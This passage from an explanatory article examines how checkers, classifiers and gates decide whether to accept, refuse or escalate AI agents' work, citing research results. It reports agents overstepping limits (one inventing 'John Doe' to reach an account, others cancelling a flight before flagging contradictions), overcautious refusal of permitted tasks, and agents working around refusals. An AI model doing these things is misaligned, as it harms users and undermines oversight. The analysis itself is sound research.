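In the customer records example, *A* was 100. Suppose each new attempt costs 5. With the checker that refuses 10% of correct work, the company should accept a claim whose probability of being correct is above 0.79, down from the original threshold of 0.95. With the checker that refuses 50%, the threshold falls to 0.66. A claim that looks fairly good may be better than what another attempt would produce. If the company can instead keep the old system running and have someone look at the migration, the 0.95 threshold still applies.

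### When attempts are not independent

The arithmetic assumes that each attempt and its verdict are independent of the earlier ones, so that every new attempt has the same 60% chance of being correct and the checker is as likely to make a mistake on the fifth attempt as on the first. Both parts of this assumption can be wrong.

A faulty checker often makes the same mistake every time. Yin and colleagues traced most false refusals to checkers that refuse everything submitted for a task. Suppose half of the checkers do this, and the other half accept all correct work and 20% of wrong work. On average, half of all correct work is refused, as in the fourth row of the table. But only 11.8% of accepted results are wrong, because only the second group of checkers accepts anything. The false refusals don't lower the quality of accepted results, but half of the tasks never end. So the loss of quality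 in the table requires either false refusals that occur randomly across attempts, or a checker that refuses correct solutions but accepts some wrong ones.

Agents also repeat their own mistakes. In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the other 40%. Suppose its checker refuses 10% of correct work and accepts 20% of wrong work, and, like a language model, can change its verdict when it examines the same work again. Each additional attempt then raises the share of accepted results that are wrong, from 12.9% with a single attempt to 24.6% with a limit of three. If the agent resubmits until the checker accepts, the share reaches 40%, the same as with no checker, because every result, right or wrong, is eventually accepted.

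Real agents fall somewhere between this case and the table. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra work through chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The error rate varied sharply between points in the chains, so a model with one error rate and independent attempts did not fit the data. In the StateAct experiment, the agent fully solved 23 of the 77 tasks that the checker never sent back (30%) and six of the 28 that it did send back (21%). The numbers are small, but refused tasks may be harder than average. If so, another attempt is less likely to succeed than the first was.

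Giving the agent a good reason for a refusal makes its next claim more likely to be right. The agent with eight of the 21 cities kept the finished cells and learned that the others were missing.

### Refusing single actions

Some systems check each action before it takes effect, and if an action is refused, the agent has to propose something else. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this on τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the plain setup, the agent's actions ran immediately. In another, the same model also acted as planner and checker, and the checker's instructions included the company's rules. If the checker refused an action, the agent received its criticism and could try up to three times.

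A safe success is a conversation that ended in the correct state without breaking a rule. Changing a booking before verifying the customer's identity, for example, breaks a rule. The table compares the plain agent with the agent whose checker had the rules.

| Model and domain | Success, plain | Success, checked | Safe success, plain | Safe success, checked | Tokens, checked vs plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
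| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The additional planning and checking multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8 and hardly changed overall success. Safe success improved noticeably only for GLM-4-9B in the airline tasks. The highest rate in the study, 5.3%, came from a version whose checker did not have the rules.

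Sah and colleagues explain this mainly by the agents' failure to find a permitted alternative after a refusal. They report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-OSS-20B's retail results, where nearly every successful conversation still broke a rule. The usual violation was an invented identifier. In one case without a checker, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. A checker that reads only text may not detect that nobody supplied the name.

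The paper's figures also suggest that a refusal did less damage than the low recovery rates imply. Conversations with at least one refusal but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for conversations with neither, so the agents usually failed even without either problem. The success rate fell to 7.7% in conversations with both.

Checks with fixed rules did much better in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), which added four short programs to the airline tasks of tau2-bench. Before the agent changes a booking, each program compares the proposed change with the database and one of the airline's rules. If the change breaks the rule, the program blocks it and gives the agent the reason. The programs don't call a language model, so each check adds almost no cost. With GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250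 runs in each condition, and a repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment.

In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid. The program checks the booking instead of relying on the customer's account. Agents with these checks solved the task in all 16 runs, while agents without them solved it in at most one of 16. In another task, the checks also blocked forbidden changes, but the agent failed all five runs because it kept getting the same refusal and never found a permitted plan.

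Of the four programs, the one for cancellations accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and all 161 of its refusals were right. The baggage program was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals, and removing it from a larger set of checks slightly raised the success rate. If a program crashes, the harness lets the action proceed, as Robinson's first signals let trains proceed when they failed. This avoids some false refusals but leaves the booking unprotected.

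### Limits on attempts

An agent that repeats a refused action can continue until its budget runs out, and if its work is wrong, each new attempt gives the checker another chance to miss the error. A harness therefore needs a limit on repeated attempts. In The Verifier Tax, more than 95% of refusals were not directly followed by another refusal. In 28 conversations, the checker refused three proposals in a row, giving the same reason each time. Sah and colleagues conclude that a limit of five or ten would have made almost no difference.

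A harness can also avoid some repeat attempts by finding out why the result is missing. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested this on a service that stores files at several sites, where a change at one site takes time to appear at another. In the main task, the agent had to copy a file to a second site within 30 seconds. A program outside the agent's control checked for the file every three seconds. If the file did not arrive and the agent had never issued a valid copy command, the harness sent the agent back with the correct destination. If the agent had issued the command, the harness waited and checked again. If the cause was unclear, the harness checked once more before deciding.

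The harness allowed three rounds and 120 seconds, after which it recorded the task as "unverified". Of 112 runs, 109 ended with a confirmed copy, and later observations contradicted none of them. The other three ended as unverified, and all came from the half of the runs in which the researchers had delayed the transfer by 35 seconds, which made the first deadline impossible to meet.

In the 56 runs without this delay, the first attempt failed 29 times. The harness recovered 16 of those runs by sending the agent back and 13 by checking again. It would have completed at most 40 of the 56 if it had only waited and checked again, while always sending the agent back would have led to 13 unnecessary attempts. For the two models with billing records, the checks and extra attempts together added 5% to 17% to the cost of the model. This is far less than in The Verifier Tax, presumably because the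 checker was an ordinary program and not a language model.

Pressure to finish can also lead agents to work around a refusal, so the harness itself has to enforce its restrictions. Orzechowski and colleagues' harness did this when it blocked 117 attempted calls to tools outside the task's list.

When the attempts run out, the harness in The Verifier Tax lets the last proposal through. This happened in 28 conversations, only one of which succeeded. The rule lets the conversation continue, but it drops the default of refusing in the cases where the checker has objected most often.

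Zhao and colleagues give a formula for this policy. If the harness stops after *M* attempts and keeps the last result even though the checker refused it, the probability that the final result is wrong is

(1 − *g*)*α* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*M*)/*s* + (1 − *s*)^(*M* − 1) × (1 − *g*)(1 − *α*)

The first term is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong result within the attempt limit. The second is the chance that the agent reaches the last attempt and gets it wrong, and the harness keeps the result even though the checker refused it. For the earlier agent, with a limit of three attempts and a checker that refuses 10% of correct work, 16.8% of final results are wrong. If the harness withholds the last refused result instead, 12.9% of the results it delivers are wrong, and 5.5% of tasks end without a result.

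With the checker that refuses 50% of correct work, the harness would withhold results in 23.8% of tasks, and 48% of those results would be correct. "Unverified" is therefore a more accurate label for them than "failed", and whoever receives the task can see from it that the work may already be finished. That person also needs the last result and the reasons for the refusals, because three identical reasons may mean that the agent is stuck or the checker is faulty.

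In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude looks for another approach when an action is blocked, and repeated blocks eventually lead to a request for the user's permission. A newsletter article, *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, gives the limits as three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The second limit catches an agent that never reaches three in a row because it alternates between permitted and forbidden actions.

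Setting the limits too low also causes problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop looking closely at them. If every refusal went straight to a person, they would see many faults that the agent could have fixed in one more attempt, and they might approve the few serious ones out of habit.

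## Asking for a stronger check instead of refusing

When its classifier keeps blocking an action, Claude Code asks the user about it instead of accepting or refusing it. Asking takes a little of the user's attention but gets better evidence. The break-even rule compared only accepting and refusing, so it needs a third option, which is to ask for a stronger check.

### When checking is the cheapest choice

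Suppose a stronger check is always right and causes a loss of *K*, including any delay. Finished work then goes through and unfinished work doesn't, so *K* is the only loss. As before, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A* from accepting the claim and *pR* from refusing it.

Checking costs less than accepting if *K* < (1 − *p*)*A*, which means *p* < 1 − *K*/*A*. It costs less than refusing if *K* < *pR*, which means *p* > *K*/*R*. It is therefore the best choice when

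*K*/*R* < *p* < 1 − *K*/*A*

Suppose an agent reports that it has prepared a company's monthly payroll. Paying wrong salaries would lose the company 100, holding back a correct payroll would lose it 20, and having an accountant check the payroll would cost 5. The accountant should check the payroll if the probability that it is correct is between 5/20 = 0.25 and 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. Below 0.25 the company should refuse it unchecked, and above 0.95 it should accept it unchecked.

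| Probability that the payroll is correct | Accept | Refuse | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 19.8 | 5 |

Without an accountant, the company would refuse every payroll below 0.83 and accept every payroll above it. With one, the accountant checks many of the payrolls the company would have refused, as well as those between 0.83 and 0.95 that it would have accepted.

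If the check is too expensive, the band disappears. It exists only if *K*/*R* is less than 1 − *K*/*A*. Moving both terms with *K* to one side gives *K*(1/*R* + 1/*A*) < 1, and therefore

*K* < *AR*/(*A* + *R*)

For the payroll, a check is worth at most 2,000/120, or about 16.7. This equals the expected loss at a probability of 0.83, where accepting and refusing are equally bad and a check is worth most. In the customer records example, a check is worth at most 4.8, because a false refusal causes a loss of only 5 and there is little loss for better evidence to prevent.

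Statisticians have used a rule of this kind since Chow's work in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the rule for a program that sorts items into two classes. Leaving an item unclassified carries a penalty of *c*, and a mistake carries a penalty of 1. The program should leave an item unclassified if the probability of the first class is between *c* and 1 − *c*, which is the band above with *A* = *R* = 1 and *K* = *c*. The probability doesn't have to be exact. With *c* at 0.2, for example, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

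### Weak checks and strong checks

In practice, *p* often comes from a check that is easy to run, such as a model's score for a piece of work. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call this weak verification in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. Strong verification is the most reliable check available, such as a person's inspection or a test in the real setting. The researchers measure what share of wrong answers the system accepts, what share of correct answers it refuses, and how often it uses the strong check. An answer sent to the strong check cannot add to either error, because they treat that check's result as the truth.

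If the weak scores are calibrated, meaning that 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are correct, the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts answers above the upper one, refuses answers below the lower one and sends the rest to the strong check.

Calibration alone doesn't make a weak check useful. Suppose 60% of payrolls are correct and a weak check gives every payroll a score of 0.6. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but every payroll goes to the accountant, at a cost of 5 each. Another calibrated check gives 60% of the payrolls a score of 0.98 and the rest a score of 0.03. The company can then accept the first group and refuse the second, with an average loss of 1.44 and no work for the accountant. The second check's scores are closer to 0 and 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

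If the weak check stays the same, a system may need to run the strong check more often to reduce both kinds of error. It has to raise the upper threshold to accept fewer wrong answers and lower the lower threshold to refuse fewer correct ones. Both changes widen the band between the thresholds, where answers go to the strong check. A system that refuses by default and has no strong check refuses every answer in that band.

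The thresholds are hard to set in advance, so the researchers' algorithm adjusts them as it runs. Suppose the target is to accept 5% of wrong answers. Whenever the strong check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the upper threshold by 0.95 of a step if the answer's weak score was above it, and otherwise lowers it by 0.05 of a step. These movements balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold. The lower threshold works the same way for correct answers.

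The algorithm also has to send a few random answers from outside the band to the strong check. Without these spot checks, it could accept nearly everything without ever detecting that many answers were wrong. Each spot check gets more weight in the adjustment because it represents many similar answers that nobody checked.

In one experiment, a language model solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. The table gives the results for several targets, each applied to both error rates.

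| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Target 0.1% | 43.1% | 3.31 |
| Target 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Target 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Target 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With a 1% target, the system solved nearly as many puzzles as it did with a strong check on every step, using 46% fewer strong checks. With a 0.1% target, it used more checks but solved no more puzzles. On the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics dataset, the weak scores were less decisive and the reduction in strong checks was smaller. The system solved 60% of these problems with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when every step got a strong check.

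The algorithm controls the error rates only on average across all answers. A company could meet a 5% target overall while accepting far more than 5% of the wrong answers in one kind of task, such as refunds.

### Letting the stakes decide

The band also depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act on facts stored in earlier sessions. In its example, an agent remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent can use the address unchecked for some printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

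The rule gives the same result if we take 0.72 as the probability that the address is right. Suppose we assign a loss of 2 to a check, 20 to an unnecessary refusal and 5 to misdirected documents. Checking is then worthwhile only if the probability is between 0.10 and 0.60, so the agent should ship the documents. If the loss from a misdirected parcel is 500, the upper limit rises to 0.996, and the agent should check.

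The researchers' system, AMV-Guard, sits between the agent's decision and its execution. It lists the facts the action depends on and estimates how likely each is to be wrong. It then calculates whether any available check is worth the resources it would use. A check has value only if its result could change what happens next. If a check is worthwhile, the system runs the best one, updates the estimates and repeats the calculation. Finally, it lets the action proceed, stops it, or returns it to the agent with the new information.

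Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard on ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone functions such as messaging and settings, after changing some of the facts the agent remembered. At the main setting, the gate let through no harmful actions, but only 44.3% of cases proceeded in the run that the paper plots (44.17% on average over three runs). These two figures count different things:

- The harm figure is the share of all cases in which the gate allowed the agent's original action and that action did harm.
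- The other figure, called coverage, is the share of all cases in which any action approved by the gate took place, including a revised one.

Low coverage may look like excessive refusal, but two-thirds of the original actions would have done harm. The average result for 600 cases breaks down as follows:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The original action was safe and went ahead | 200 |
| A revised action went ahead | 65 |
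| The agent finished without needing an action | 191 |
| The gate stopped the action for good | 144 |

The gate allowed every safe original action, so none of the 144 final refusals blocked a safe original action. In some of those cases, though, a different action might have completed the task that the refusal left undone.

The harm figure of zero excludes the 40 test cases, out of 640, in which the agent had chosen the wrong action or misunderstood the request from the start. With these included, 7% of all runs ended in harm. A gate that checks remembered facts can't prevent an agent from using correct facts for the wrong purpose.

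Calibrating the probabilities matters as much as the rule. With raw confidence values, the gate ran no checks, let 99% of cases through and allowed harm in 66%. Calibrated probabilities reduced harm in the same test to zero.

Results were worse on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, where the researchers used a simplified version of the gate. It allowed 71% of the safe actions, and harmful ones went ahead in 8% of cases. Checking everything lowered the harmful rate only slightly, to 6%, and allowed only 55% of the safe actions. The agent completed 11% of its tasks under that policy, compared with 28% with AMV-Guard and 35.5% with no gate.

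### A check that can be wrong

So far the strong check has always been right. Suppose instead that it gives the right answer with probability *r*, whether or not the work is finished, and that the company follows its verdict. The expected loss from checking is then

*K* + (1 − *r*) × ((1 − *p*)*A* + *pR*)

For a payroll with a 60% chance of being correct, refusing has an expected loss of 12. Asking an accountant who is right 90% of the time lowers the loss to 5 + 0.1 × 52 = 10.2. If the accountant is right only 80% of the time, the loss is 15.4, and the company should refuse the payroll without asking. Asking is worthwhile only if the accountant is right at least 87% of the time.

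Wang and colleagues prove that higher stakes can first make an imperfect check worthwhile and then make it useless. In the payroll example, where the payroll has a 60% chance of being correct and the accountant is right 90% of the time, the company should accept the payroll if the loss *A* from wrong salaries is below about 17, check it if *A* is between 17 and 145, and refuse it without checking if *A* is higher. The accountant's approval would raise the probability that the payroll is correct to 93%. If *A* is above 270, even 93% is too low to accept the payroll, so the accountant's answer could not change the decision.

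This is a good argument for refusing by default when a false acceptance would be disastrous and the only available check is mediocre. The argument fails if the check is perfect, because checking is then better than refusing however high the stakes are, as long as it costs less than *pR*.

### Whether agents know when not to act

A simpler design would let the agent decide when to stop or ask. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTABSTAIN* with 17 models and 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is safe to carry out, and the other differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to act, such as missing information, a broken tool or contradictory records. In the second task, the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification without taking the critical action.

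An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and held back correctly in 59.1% of the others. Newer models may do better, but in this study, models that were good at acting were not reliably good at holding back.

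Lack of information explains only some of the failures. In tasks where the problem became visible partway through, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the evidence. In other cases, the agent objected only after acting. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, leaving the traveller without a flight.

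Agents also hold back when they should act. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 18.8% of the tasks it should have carried out, and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.4%. Liu and colleagues then added a strict instruction to refuse or ask whenever a request was ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to verify.

| Model | Pairs correct, before | Pairs correct, after | Wrongly held back, before | Wrongly held back, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
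| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 62.9% | 5.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 58.2% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 51.2% | 18.8% | 40.7% |

The instruction helped the two models that acted too readily and harmed the one that was already cautious. For Claude Opus 4.7, it reduced the rate of failing to hold back by about 14 percentage points and increased the rate of holding back wrongly by about 22. If half of tasks call for holding back, as in the benchmark, the instruction is worthwhile only if failing to hold back is at least about 1.6 times as harmful as holding back wrongly. If only 5% of tasks call for it, the ratio has to be at least about 30. The benchmark scores a question the same as a flat refusal, though a question is usually much less trouble for the user.

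Models also differ in the threshold they apply. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and either act on them or escalate them to a person. The models received an estimate of each prediction's likely accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its predictions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Two other models would have escalated more than half even at a stated accuracy of 100%. The right threshold is 1 − *K*/*A*, the upper end of the band, so it should depend on *K* and *A*, not on the model.

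Telling GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as asking, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small model trained on worked examples of the calculation chose correctly almost every time when it received the accuracy estimate, but only about 84% of the time without one. An ordinary program can easily do the calculation, but estimating *p* is difficult, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

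*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) places the decision to pause in the software around the agent. Before each tool call, a checkpoint tests whether a required detail is missing, whether the system's state is uncertain and whether the user has approved the action. Depending on the problem, the software asks the user, runs one limited check or hands the case to a person.

With GPT-4o, written instructions to be careful raised the share of hazardous actions blocked from 53.3% to 83.3%, but cut the share of authorised actions carried out from 79.2% to 4.2%. The checkpoint blocked 90.0% of hazardous actions and allowed 91.7% of authorised ones. There were only 24 authorised actions, so the percentages for them are rough. The limited check looks up the state at most five times, half a second apart, so it would miss a payment that arrives 90 seconds late, like those in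 Li's experiments.

### When the stronger check is scarce or no better

The cost *K* rises when many cases need the same check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a company's capacity to review code does not grow just because its agents write more. If a backlog doubles the cost of checking a payroll to 10, the band shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.90. At 15 it covers only 0.75 to 0.85, and above 16.7 it disappears. A fixed rule to escalate every unclear case does not account for this rising cost, and can overload reviewers as the blackout overloaded Waymo's staff.

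When reviewers are scarce, they should first check the cases where accepting and refusing both have a high expected loss. Refusing a payroll with an 80% chance of being correct has an expected loss of 16, so a check that costs 5 saves 11. At 30%, the same check saves only 1. Sorting by uncertainty alone would put a payroll at 50% first, even though checking it saves only 5.

A more expensive check is not always stronger. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, letting a language model work as an agent with tools multiplied the cost by 2.2 to 4.4. The agent caught more bad citations but also raised more false alarms, and an ordinary program with no language model performed comparably. A human reviewer can also be a weak check if they see too little of the work, see it too late or have no authority to stop it.

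Some tasks have no decisive test. Experts can disagree about whether a presentation for investors meets a requirement, as the bankers who graded work for Dücker and colleagues sometimes did. Another reviewer's opinion may be useful, but it doesn't settle the matter. Other tasks have a definite answer that arrives too late, as when a payment may still be in transit.

When no useful check is left, the choice is again between accepting and refusing the claim. AMV-Guard stops the action if it depends on a fact that no available check can confirm. Stopping the payroll would be right if the claim had a 0.60 probability of being true, but wrong at 0.90, because the break-even point is 0.83.
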